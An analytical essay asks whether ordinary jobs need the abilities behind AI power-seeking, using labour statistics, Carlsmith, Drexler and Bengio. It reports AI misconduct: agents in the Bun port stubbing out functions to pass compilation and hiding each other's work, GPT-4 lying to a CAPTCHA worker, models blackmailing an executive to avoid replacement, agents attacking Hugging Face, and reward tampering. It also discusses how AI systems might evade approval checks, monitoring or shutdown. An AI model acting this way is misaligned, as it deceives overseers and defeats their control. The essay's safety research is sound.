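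Software could already do some sales work before current language models existed. In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Luo, Tong and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a Chinese financial company to sales calls from a chatbot or a human worker. When the chatbot didn't disclose that it was a machine, it sold about as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When it disclosed this at the start of the call, purchases fell by nearly 80%. The chatbot could follow a script for a simple product, but it presumably had no rich model of the customer. So the "required" mark for sales representatives doesn't apply to every job that involves selling.

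It does apply to large negotiated accounts. Suppose the pump maker's sales representative wants to sell €2 million of pumps to a water utility. According to the research firm Gartner, a typical complex business purchase involves six to ten people. Here they might include the engineer who will run the pumps, a finance director who wants a lower price, and a lawyer who dislikes the warranty. The representative has to find out who can approve the purchase, who can block it, and what each of them fears.

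In one week she might arrange a test for the engineer, get her own sales director to approve a discount, and delay the price discussion until the finance director is back from holiday. The sale could take nine months. A representative who sends the right brochure to someone who can't sign the contract is unlikely to make the sale, so for an account like this, planning and some understanding of power go from helpful to nearly essential.

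She also has to bring in new money, which neither the engineer nor the bookkeeper does, although the pump maker keeps it.

Some salespeople have also hidden things from their employer. In 2016, American regulators fined Wells Fargo $185 million because employees had opened accounts that customers hadn't asked for. The bank had dismissed about 5,300 people for this over several years. Many employees found their sales targets impossible to meet honestly, so some opened fake accounts to reach them. Selling bank accounts didn't require deception, and the fake accounts were worth almost nothing to the bank. But the targets made deception useful to the employees, much as an impossible test made cheating useful to OpenAI's agents.

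### Engineering and the port of Bun

A mechanical engineer at the pump maker might spend a week on one leaking seal. She measures the wear, suspects that the shaft vibrates, changes a drawing and orders a test part. When the test fails, she tries a softer material. She has to plan, because each result changes her next step, but she can do nearly all of this work without thinking about who holds power in the company.

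Software engineers also do less solitary work than outsiders may expect. *Today Was a Good Day* (Meyer et al., 2019) surveyed Microsoft developers about nearly 6,000 workdays and found that they spent about 15% of their time writing code and about as much in meetings. An engineer who understands what a colleague needs will waste less effort, although many good engineers work from a clear specification and rarely have to guess.

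*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how people and AI agents divided a large engineering project. Sumner moved Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust, mainly because Rust prevents many of the memory errors that had caused crashes. The old program had 535,496 lines, and Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew it well would have needed about a year to rewrite it.

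He did it in 11 days with about 50 workflows, which are programs that repeatedly give AI agents a task, collect their work and have other agents check it. Typically one agent wrote code, two others looked for mistakes, and another applied the corrections. At peak, 64 copies of Claude worked at once. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's normal prices.

Sumner set the project's direction himself, deciding to attempt the port, to convert everything at once, and to keep the new code as close as possible to the old. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns, and tried the method on three files before using it on all 1,448. For most of the 11 days, he read the agents' output and changed the workflows when something went wrong. He also checked that the tests were really running before he merged the new code into the main version, and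 treated releasing it to the public as a separate decision.

Within about two minutes of the start of the first full run, agents began using commands that hid or discarded each other's work, so Sumner banned those commands. Later he wanted every part of the program to compile, or translate into a form the computer can run. Some agents achieved this by replacing the faulty functions with empty ones, and wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any code that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

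This required Sumner to model other agents, although they were AI agents. He had to predict how they would misread an instruction and why an agent might be too ready to accept code it had written. So he showed the reviewers only the changed code, without the author's reasoning, and told them to assume the code was wrong.

The agents themselves needed much less. One agent might fix the errors in a single file and stop, because the workflows kept track of what remained. Together, the agents did a year's worth of engineering without any one of them having to maintain a year-long plan. They used a lot of computing power but never had to obtain any. Sumner set hard limits on the memory and processing the tests could use, although the machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

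The port was unusually easy to divide up, though. The old program specified almost exactly what the new one should do, and Bun's tests made more than a million checks on some systems. An engineer designing a new pump has no comparable set of tests. The agents also missed things that the tests didn't cover, and Sumner lists 19 faults that the port introduced and the team later fixed. So the project is good evidence that AI can carry out a large, well-specified engineering job in small pieces, but weaker evidence about design work, in which people discover what they want as they go.

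Sumner is also not neutral, because he works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and made the model he used. Willison (2026) independently checked one of his claims by searching the installed copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and found the names of 563 Rust source files from Bun. This confirms that Anthropic put the new version into real use, but it doesn't verify the estimate of three engineers for a year.

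### Research and the decisions people kept

A scientist who studies corrosion might read the results of a six-month experiment on Monday and decide on Tuesday whether to continue it. On Wednesday she sets up new samples, on Thursday she argues with a colleague about a graph, and on Friday she writes part of a grant application. Tuesday's decision may take ten minutes, but if she gets it wrong, her work on the other four days may be wasted.

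Grant applications make acquiring resources a larger part of research than of engineering. Herbert and colleagues (2013) estimated that Australian scientists spent a combined 550 working years preparing one year's 3,727 proposals to the country's main medical research fund, and about four in five proposals failed. The head of a laboratory may have to win grants to keep it open. Junior scientists and those employed by companies often don't have to raise any money, so the table lists acquiring resources as an advantage.

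The two leading AI companies have both tried to measure how much of their own research AI now does. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that people can direct to do clearly specified research, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours of an agent's running time as a workday.

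OpenAI sorted the agents' work into six kinds: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running experiments, analysing results, and communicating them. The categories came from Epoch AI, which based them partly on O*NET. Agents did more of every kind of work in August than in January, but high-level planning was still a very small share of the text they produced. This measure probably understates planning, because deciding to drop a project takes one sentence, while the code for the next one may take thousands of lines.

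The agents also needed human help at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. According to OpenAI, people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. The word "intern" therefore seems fair, since a good intern can run a three-day experiment but somebody else decides whether it is worth the time.

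Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index later that month. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index rates work from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, but no measured area had reached AL5.

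An AL4 system can still depend on a person to choose the problem. To reach AL5, it would have to identify a problem, work out what needs doing, develop and test a solution, and put it into use, all without human involvement. Much of the difference between the two levels is therefore whether the system can choose what to do and is allowed to do it. A rise from 1% to 26% shows that agents can carry out more of a project, but it is poor evidence that they can choose good projects.

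Results on CORE-Bench, a test described in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, also fit this distinction. A model gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce its results. AI systems went from about 20% success in 2024 to nearly perfect scores 15 months later. Reproducing a paper can take careful planning, but somebody else has already picked the question and shown that it has an answer.

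Both companies rate their own work, and both have reasons to appear advanced. Anthropic built its index from internal records, including Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. If a model overrated its own contribution, the 26% figure could be too high.

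In something closer to an outside check, METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing its staff, and published its findings on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that human researchers remained in control and used AI mainly as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Anthropic's models had improved on benchmarks about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI.

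That estimate is rough. METR considers anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and the published report leaves out most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, which Anthropic removed. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees guessed that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these guesses as very weak evidence, and they are hard to reconcile with a company moving about twice as fast, unless work that the models don't speed up now causes most of the delay.

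People keeping a decision for themselves doesn't show that AI lacks the ability to make it. A company might want humans to decide whether to deploy a new model even if an AI could judge better, just as the pump maker might keep a human signature on large orders. But here a lack of ability seems to be part of the reason. In a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

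### How much employment needs these abilities

No standard employment statistic counts jobs by these five abilities, but the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' occupation groups allow a rough estimate. The figures below come from its *Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics* for May 2023. They are a few years old, but groups this broad change size slowly. Total pay is the number of workers multiplied by their average wage. The sales figure is approximate because it subtracts cashiers and retail salespeople from the Bureau's larger group.

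| Occupation group | Workers (millions) | Total pay ($ billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 10.5 | 1,446 |
| Legal | 1.2 | 166 |
| Business and financial | 10.1 | 914 |
| Sales, without cashiers and retail salespeople | 6.4 | 480 |
| Computing and engineering | 7.7 | 838 |
| Science | 1.4 | 122 |
| Teaching, healthcare and social work | 20.4 | 1,671 |
| Healthcare support, personal care and protective services | 13.6 | 589 |
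| Everyone else | 80.5 | 3,716 |
| Total | 151.9 | 9,942 |

The low estimate for each ability counts only groups whose typical job seems to require it. For planning, these are management, law, computing and engineering, and science, where people often have to keep a project on course for months:

(10.5 + 1.2 + 7.7 + 1.4) / 151.9 = 13.7% of workers

(1,446 + 166 + 838 + 122) / 9,942 = 25.9% of pay

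The high estimate adds groups where the ability is an advantage, or where workers need it at a lower level. For planning, these are business and financial work; sales; and teaching, healthcare and social work. Adding them brings the totals to 38% of workers and 57% of pay. The next table shows the same calculation for the other abilities. The high estimates are generous because they count a whole group even when only some of its workers need the ability.

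| Ability | Groups in the low estimate | Groups added in the high estimate | Share of workers | Share of pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic planning | Management, legal, computing and engineering, science | Business and financial, sales, teaching and healthcare | 14–38% | 26–57% |
| Understanding how power works | Management, legal | Business and financial, sales | 8–19% | 16–30% |
| Modelling other agents | Management, legal, sales | All others except "everyone else" | 12–47% | 21–63% |
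| Acquiring resources | Sales | Management, science | 4–12% | 5–21% |
| Evading the principal | None | None | About 0% | About 0% |
| The first three together | Management, legal | Business and financial, sales | 8–19% | 16–30% |
| The first four together | None | Management, sales | 0–11% | 0–19% |

Many jobs require planning, and many require modelling other people, but far fewer require both along with an understanding of power. Even on the high estimate, about four-fifths of workers have jobs that don't require all three. These workers include most cooks, drivers, cleaners, nurses, teachers and programmers.

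On the low estimate, jobs that need the first three abilities employ 8% of workers but account for 16% of pay, because managers and lawyers earn about twice the average. A company that wanted to sell AI labour would therefore care more about these jobs than about others that employ as many people. But even on the high estimate, it could avoid them and still sell labour for jobs that account for 70% of pay.

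The result depends heavily on where one sets the threshold for needing an ability. If only half of managers need to understand power, because the rest run small businesses such as sandwich shops, the low estimate for the first three abilities falls from 8% to about 4% of workers. One could also count only chief executives and general and operations managers, who are the most likely to need the first four abilities together. In 2023 there were about 3.7 million of them, or 2.4% of workers, and they earned about 5% of pay. A lower threshold would raise the estimate, since nearly every worker understands power if it is enough to know that anyone with the bank password could empty the account.

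Deming's independent estimate that 34% of jobs required decision-making in 2018 falls near the top of the 14–38% range for planning. This makes sense because many of those decisions involve thinking only a few hours ahead.

The Bureau's figures also leave out the self-employed, including many founders who raise money and decide how to spend it. Counting the self-employed would raise the share of workers who need the first four abilities, but probably not by much, since most of them do work more like a plasterer's than a founder's. It would hardly change the estimate for evading a principal, because self-employed people have no employer.

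## From the needs of jobs to an AI able to seek power

A company that replaced its managers and sales representatives with AI would need systems that plan, understand power, predict people and bring in money. It doesn't follow that any of these systems could seek power. That conclusion takes four premises:

1. Valuable work needs each of the five component abilities.
2. One AI system has to hold the abilities together.
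3. The level of ability that the work needs is high enough to matter.
4. The system can turn its abilities from the job to seeking power.

The comparison of jobs only partly supports the premise that work needs each ability. Fewer jobs require an understanding of power than require planning, and almost none requires evading the principal. One can repair the argument by leaving evasion out of the premise, since a system that plans, understands power and predicts people might work out how to evade its principal even though no employer asked it to. But the argument then depends more on whether a system can use its abilities for new purposes, because it would never have practised evasion at work.

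### One planner made of several systems

An employer can't combine one person's skill at planning with another's understanding of colleagues in a single worker, but a company that buys software can do something close to this.

Carlsmith imagines automating a chief executive's long-term planning with several systems. One predicts how a plan would affect the company's earnings, and another writes plans that the predictor rates highly. A third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth splits the chosen plan into tasks for further systems. No single system has to aim at high earnings by legal and ethical means. But together they choose actions by their expected results, using a broad picture of the business, so the combined system plans with strategic awareness. The designers intended this here, but Carlsmith adds that systems built from parts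 might also start to behave like agents when nobody intended it.

Suppose the pump maker builds its purchasing system this way. The plan-writer proposes 10,000 plans, of which 100 involve something the director would forbid, such as splitting a large order so that no part of it needs her approval. If the checker misses 2% of these, two get through. The system then picks the cheapest plan that passed, which may well be one that avoids waiting for approval. In that case the system as a whole gets round the director, even though no single part aims to.

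The system could even learn to protect itself this way. If the predictor learns from past records that orders arrive late whenever someone switches off the planning software, it will give higher scores to plans that keep the software running.

Dividing the work still helps. Staff can read a plan before the system splits it into tasks, replace a checker that makes mistakes, or do one of the steps themselves. Carlsmith thinks people in the chain could be a useful check, but only if their part constrains what the system does. A manager who approves every plan without reading it doesn't constrain the system. Carlsmith also expects companies to automate more and more of the chain, because slow human steps will hold back increasingly fast machines.

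### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) argues at book length against assuming that advanced AI will take the form of one general agent. He points out that researchers had mostly pictured superintelligence as a mind, using an abstraction that began as an idealised model of human decision makers. He proposed looking at how people produce AI systems and what tasks the systems perform.

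Drexler calls his alternative comprehensive AI services. One service might translate contracts, another design pumps, and another forecast demand. Since AI can also develop new services, the collection could eventually do anything a general agent could. In his talk *Reframing Superintelligence* (EA Global, 2018), he explained that "comprehensive" plays the same role here as "general" does in "artificial general intelligence". The services can include agents, but only as products that people build for particular jobs.

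If Drexler is right, valuable work doesn't require one system with all the abilities, because a collection of narrower systems can supply them together. The pump maker would use one service to translate contracts and another to forecast demand, and neither service could run the company.

Carlsmith accepts part of this. A system that excelled at one kind of scientific research but was poor at hacking, persuasion, investing and military strategy would seem about as useful for curing cancer as a more general one, and much less dangerous. He notes that farmers have very general skills, but automating agriculture doesn't require robot farmers. But employers value military generals, chief executives and some researchers for their breadth. He adds that many of Drexler's arguments concern agents that improve themselves or have unlimited goals. An AI that runs a pump factory needs neither property,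 so those arguments don't show that the factory could do without an agent.

Specialisation isn't always safe. In Carlsmith's example, a system that is good only at breaking into computers and copying itself could spread widely and be very hard to remove, even if it lacked most of a manager's abilities.

Language models have made Drexler's proposal harder to judge. Four years after the report, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he wrote that his conceptual model fitted reality quite well, even though the technology was far from anything he had anticipated. That seems half right. Companies sell AI for particular tasks, and the agents that ported Bun each did a small piece of the work. But one general model can run translation, coding and negotiating services, so it has the abilities for all of them even when someone assigns it a single narrow task.

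### An AI that explains but doesn't act

A more radical proposal is to leave out the planning. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called Scientist AI, designed to understand the world without pursuing goals in it. Its world model generates theories that explain the available data, and its inference machine uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The pump maker's director could ask how likely a foundry is to deliver by September. The system would answer "70%" and explain why, but it wouldn't contact the foundry itself.

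Even a forecaster can affect events. If it predicts that a foundry will go bankrupt, customers may leave and cause the bankruptcy. A system that somehow came to aim at accurate forecasts might learn to make them come true. To prevent this, Bengio and colleagues would have the system answer as if it didn't exist or had no influence. They would also set in advance what it trains on, so that its effects on the real world don't change its score. They expect more computing power to make it both safer and more accurate, because its training has a single best solution, which a larger system would approach more closely.

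They see three main uses for it: helping scientists, helping to develop more advanced AI safely, and checking what AI agents propose to do. If it were used to check purchasing, it would estimate the chance that each order would cause serious harm. If the director accepted a risk of at most one in 1,000, the system would block every order whose estimated risk was higher.

A Scientist AI could do little ordinary work alone. In this last use, for example, the pump maker would still need an agent or a person to place the orders. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that many tasks people perform require agency, but they argue that designing good scientific experiments doesn't, because one can work out from the system's predictions which experiment would be most informative.

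A Scientist AI would have some of the abilities on the list. Its designers want it to understand deceptive agents and predict what they will do, so it would know a lot about power and other minds. Somebody could then add the planning from outside, with a short program that uses the AI to pick which of 1,000 plans is most likely to make money, carries out that plan, and repeats the process. The combined system would be something like Carlsmith's chief executive made of parts.

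The 2025 paper sets out a research plan, and in June of that year Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, with about $30 million from donors to develop the idea. A plan alone can't show how well such a system would do a job; researchers would need to build a working Scientist AI and compare it with agents on the same tasks.

### What customers want

Agents may outcompete safer designs. Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that AI that only gives people information will be less intelligent, efficient and valuable than AI that acts. Having a person approve and carry out every step slows the work down. An agent can also learn more because it can choose which data to collect and which calculations to run.

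Carlsmith quotes the same writer, Gwern Branwen, putting the commercial side more bluntly. Branwen's example is that people don't want good advice from Google Maps about a route, because they would rather be at their destination without driving. Similarly, the pump maker's director wants the castings rather than an accurate forecast that they will be late.

Branwen accepts that regulation, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to remain. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, agrees, saying that AI companies are trying to make their systems more agentic because users want it.

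The spread of AI agents since 2025 suggests that Branwen was right about the demand for them. But a customer who wants an agent to buy castings isn't asking for one that understands who can switch it off. The customer probably wouldn't care whether one system or five did the buying, as long as the castings arrived. Demand for agents is therefore a strong reason to expect AI workers to plan, but a weaker reason to expect one system to have the whole combination of abilities.

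### When people supply what is missing

Even if no AI system had all the abilities, people could supply the missing ones. A dishonest finance manager might use an AI that writes perfect invoices but understands nothing about power. She knows which auditor is on holiday, decides what to steal, and keeps the money. Similarly, Stuxnet, a simpler piece of software that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, was a computer worm that relied on its builders for its strategy.

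This danger could arrive earlier than a power-seeking AI because it requires less of the AI. But it supports a different conclusion, because the finance manager is the one seeking power. Her employer can guard against her with the usual audits and police, she can direct only a limited number of AI systems at once, and her instructions to them leave records.

People can also help an AI system, knowingly or not. The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book mentions an OpenAI model that thought of a way to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to keep out software. The model was GPT-4, being tested before its 2023 release. Testers helped it contact a freelancer, and when he asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to have poor eyesight.

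A system that can't pass a bank's identity check might likewise find someone who can. Lacking one practical skill is therefore weaker protection than lacking the ability to plan, because hiring a person for an hour to hold a passport up to a camera is fairly easy, but finding someone to plan for it is much harder for a system that can't plan.

### Why capable employees don't take over

The pump maker's general manager plans, understands power, predicts people and can raise money. She could probably hide something from the board for a while. Yet she has not tried to take over the company, and nobody worries that she will take over the country. Managers occasionally do seize power. In 751, Pepin the Short, who governed the Frankish kingdom on behalf of its king, deposed the king and took the throne. But millions of people have comparable abilities and don't try to seize power.

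At least four things hold them back, and some of these would restrain an AI much less.

| Restraint | How it limits an employee | What changes if the worker is an AI that can run as many copies |
|---|---|---|
| Limited skill | She is very good at a few things and average at most others | The copies share the same weaknesses but can make many attempts |
| One body | She can do one thing at a time and needs accomplices for the rest | The copies can divide up the work, if they have computers to run on |
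| Law | She could lose her job, her savings and her freedom | Nobody can imprison it, but it can't own property or sign contracts either |
| Motive | She may be content, loyal or afraid | The copies probably have similar motives, so they are likely to act alike |

Copying does more for quantity than for quality. A thousand average negotiators don't add up to one brilliant one. But many attempts can make up for limited skill when failure is cheap. Suppose a copy has a 1% chance of finding a flaw in a program. If 300 copies try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

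1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

The real figure would be lower, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. And when someone is watching, extra attempts can hurt. If each attempt to deceive the director has a 5% chance of making her suspicious, the chance that she still suspects nothing after 100 attempts is

0.95^100 ≈ 0.6%

So copies would help an AI most with work it can do unobserved, such as searching software for flaws, and least with dealing with people who remember the last attempt.

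Copying weakens the restraint of having one body more than any other. A human embezzler who needs help has to find accomplices, pay them and trust them to keep quiet. Carlsmith notes that AI systems are much easier to duplicate than brains, and that information is easier to pass between them. Bengio and colleagues point out that even an AI that only imitated human goals and thinking could surpass people by communicating faster and running many instances in parallel. A group of AI agents can form within days, as when about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

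The pump maker's system may not be able to fully copy itself, though. If the company rents its model over the internet, the model stays on the developer's computers. The system could start more sessions, but the developer could end all of them at once. It would be much harder to stop if it obtained the model's files and a place to run them.

Law restrains people partly by limiting what they can do and partly by making some actions not worth doing. Carlsmith gives the example of a contractor, Bob, who wants money for himself. That needn't be a problem, because the client pays Bob for his work, keeps him away from the company's bank account, and can rely on legal and social pressure to discourage theft. An employer can limit an AI's access in the same way, perhaps more thoroughly than Bob's. The threat of punishment is less dependable, because threatening to delete an AI deters it only if it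 cares about what happens after the deletion, and cares about that more than about what it would gain by disobeying.

Motive may be what restrains most employees, as in Carlsmith's earlier example of the woman who could steal $10 million. Human motives also vary, so if one buyer at the pump maker suggests stealing from the company, another may report him. Copies of one model are more likely to agree. If the developer has trained the model well, all 200 copies may refuse to steal, but if not, the director can't count on any of them to warn her. A few of the OpenAI agents refused to join the attack, but even they didn't alert anyone.

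Employees also hold each other in check, as do companies and countries. In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, a review of Carlsmith's report, Aschenbrenner (2021) gives this as his main reason for expecting people to contain a misaligned AI. He describes society as a collection of "depraved agents" that competition keeps in line. Amazon, for example, has enormous power and its own goals, yet society more or less directs it. He expects a power-seeking AI to emerge in a world already full of other capable AIs, including some that specialise in defending against hacking. Governments could also stop chip shipments or destroy data centres.

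In his written replies to Aschenbrenner, Carlsmith argues that AI systems could keep each other in check and still leave people powerless, just as chimpanzees have little say in the world even though no single human rules it. In his view, the outcome depends on whether people, using the AI tools they can control, can still compete with the systems they can't. He also doubts that a misaligned system would need a large share of the world's chips, since training uses far more computing power than running the finished model.

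Both arguments seem sound, but for different levels of ability. Aschenbrenner's comparison works well for an AI about as capable as a good manager, because banks, auditors and courts developed to deal with people at that level. Carlsmith's comparison with chimpanzees fits better for systems far more capable than anyone they face. In between, many copies of an AI with ordinary skills could together have the strength of a large organisation, and societies have some practice in restraining large organisations.

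Even so, people could keep an AI from taking over the world and still face many smaller failures. In the same exchange with Aschenbrenner, Carlsmith imagines an AI that copies itself onto the internet and quietly makes money there. He suspects that people might never correct this and that it would become one more background problem.

### A competent worker and the best in the world

The level of ability that matters depends on who might be harmed. A system might need only a competent bookkeeper's skill to hide a server bill from one busy director. In Carlsmith's argument, a system has to outperform the best humans at tasks that bring great power, such as military strategy or scientific research, before it can endanger humanity.

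A job that a competent person can do doesn't require anything like this. The pump maker's general manager isn't one of the world's best strategists, and the company does well enough. So the claim that ordinary work needs a dangerous level of ability is true if the danger is fraud against an employer, but mostly false if the danger is the defeat of humanity.

The higher threshold is uncertain. Carlsmith says he has yet to hear of a level that is both necessary and sufficient for the danger, and he doubts that one exists. He personally favours a threshold at which machines can do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers. This threshold is closer to ordinary work, because the danger would then come from automating nearly everything at once.

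Competition may also push companies to make AI more capable than a competent worker. If the pump maker can buy an AI that negotiates as well as its own staff, it will probably pay more for one that negotiates better than its suppliers' staff. Carlsmith expects strong incentives to keep making the leading systems more capable, which would undermine any safety plan that depends on keeping them weak.

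Yudkowsky and Soares make the stronger claim that uses which sound safe often require dangerous abilities. *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?*, in their supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, discusses a suggestion from senior people in AI that a very persuasive system could convince politicians to ban dangerous AI development. This sounds safe because the system would only talk. But if ordinary arguments are enough to convince the politicians, people can make those arguments now. If they aren't, the system would need to model people in detail and steer them to a conclusion they would otherwise resist, which is a dangerous ability in itself.

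The supplement applies similar reasoning to an AI that only produces mathematical proofs. Nobody has named a theorem whose proof would stop other companies from building dangerous AI. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that people who propose such a system imagine it as narrow when they think about safety but almost unlimited when they think about what it will achieve.

That reasoning is persuasive for projects meant to save the world, but not for a job like buying castings. The supplement applies the broader point to the economy. It observes that Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, brought no economic breakthrough, whereas ChatGPT made people expect one because it was more general. This is a fair reason to expect valuable AI to be broad, but a system can be broad without being better than people at strategy or manipulation. For example, it can translate a contract,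 fix a program and answer a supplier's email, each about as well as a competent employee.

It therefore seems more likely that AI will do much useful work before it could overpower people. AI is already doing translation and large programming projects, which supports this view. Aschenbrenner hopes that such systems will help people figure out how to align later ones, and Carlsmith agrees that this is one of the main ways things could go well. It is much less clear how long this period would last, since some abilities may reach superhuman levels while others lag. For example, the AI that out-persuaded champion debaters by text might still be a poor general manager.

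### Turning abilities from the job to power

However strong an ability is, it threatens an employer only if the system can use it for something other than the job. *If Anyone Builds It* compares this kind of transfer to driving, saying that a developer who trains an AI to drive red cars shouldn't be surprised when it can also drive blue ones.

Some job skills transfer to seeking power more readily than others. A good negotiator may need little extra training to hide a server bill from a director, since that resembles hiding a price limit from a supplier. A model that predicts how proteins fold has no comparable skill to transfer. Most jobs fall between these two. A planner who can keep a casting order on track could probably also plan an unauthorised purchase, but might not know how to keep it out of the accounts.

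Lynch and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this by giving 16 leading models ordinary duties at made-up companies. In the best-known scenario, a model that handles email learns that an executive is about to replace it and is having an affair. Many models threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the replacement. These threats against the person in charge relied on two useful office skills: reading email and working out what a colleague fears.

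Uuk and colleagues see two problems with using this as evidence of self-preservation. The scenario left harmful action as the only way for the model to protect its goal, so the model may just have been solving the problem it was given. Models also sometimes reasoned about what was good for the company rather than about their own survival. Both problems matter less for the question of ability, because a model that blackmails an executive for the company's sake has still shown that it can work out how to do it.

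### How strong the evidence was by mid-2025

The Lynch experiment is one of 19 studies that Uuk and colleagues reviewed to find out how well experiments support the eight properties on their list. Some studies bear on several properties, so the review contains 25 assessments.

Three authors separately rated each assessment on whether the study measured what it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would hold outside the experiment. For each question they chose "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", and the majority decided. A single "insufficient" made the evidence "speculative". Otherwise, mostly cautious ratings made a property weakly plausible, and mostly reasonable ones made it highly plausible. If a study's results counted against the property, the labels became weakly or highly implausible. The raters then combined the studies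 of each property into one verdict.

| Property | Studies for and against | Verdict | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 3 for | Weakly plausible | Mostly programming and other technical tasks |
| Autonomous replication | 1 for, 1 against | Speculative | The two studies conflict |
| Goal misgeneralisation | 1 for | Weakly plausible | The behaviour may have been random or inconsistent |
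| Persuasion | 2 for | Weakly plausible | Controlled settings with cooperative participants |
| Reward hacking | 2 for | Weakly plausible | Artificial training or questionable prompts |
| Self-preservation | 2 for | Weakly plausible | Staged crises that suggested a goal to the model |
| Situational awareness | 3 for, 3 against | Weakly implausible | Models may have repeated memorised text |
| Strategic deception | 6 for, 1 against | Weakly plausible | Strong hints or instructions to the models |

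"Weakly plausible" describes the quality of the evidence and doesn't mean the property is unlikely. Only one assessment was strong enough for a "highly" label, and it counted against situational awareness. No study got a "reasonable" rating for how well its results would hold in the real world.

The verdicts depend a good deal on how strict the raters are. Uuk and colleagues estimate that stricter raters would have called six of the eight properties speculative, while more lenient ones would have found agency and strategic deception highly plausible. Only the verdict on situational awareness could change from implausible to plausible, with a range from highly implausible to weakly plausible. The three raters all agreed on 60% of their 75 scores. Nearly all their disagreements were between neighbouring ratings, but this was likely to happen anyway because almost four-fifths of the individual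 ratings were "proceed with caution".

The choice of studies could also have biased the results, because the authors favoured influential papers, and papers that find alarming behaviour tend to attract more attention than those that find none. This makes it more notable that the evidence was still weak.

The rating for agency is the most informative about whether abilities can be turned to new uses. Uuk and colleagues accept that models can complete technical tasks on their own, but note that none of the three studies tests whether this carries over to very different work, such as manipulating people. One of the reward-hacking studies, by Denison and colleagues (2024), does show a small transfer. They trained models on tasks that offered increasingly serious ways to cheat, and a few models went on to rewrite the program that calculated their own reward, which nobody had trained them to do.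 This happened in less than 1% of cases, but further training didn't eliminate it.

The studies also mostly examined the properties one at a time. A system might combine them to do things that no single test would reveal, or it might fail because one of them was missing. Good scores from separate tests therefore can't show that one system could carry out a whole plan to gain power.

The review is dated because it covers models only up to mid-2025. The agents that attacked Hugging Face a year later took hacking skills they were using in an assigned test and used them against a real company, without anyone staging a crisis for them. This is stronger evidence than anything in the 19 studies that AI can use an ability outside its assignment, but the assignment also called for hacking. None of the studies trained a model for an ordinary job, such as purchasing, and then measured whether it became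 better at getting around the people in charge.
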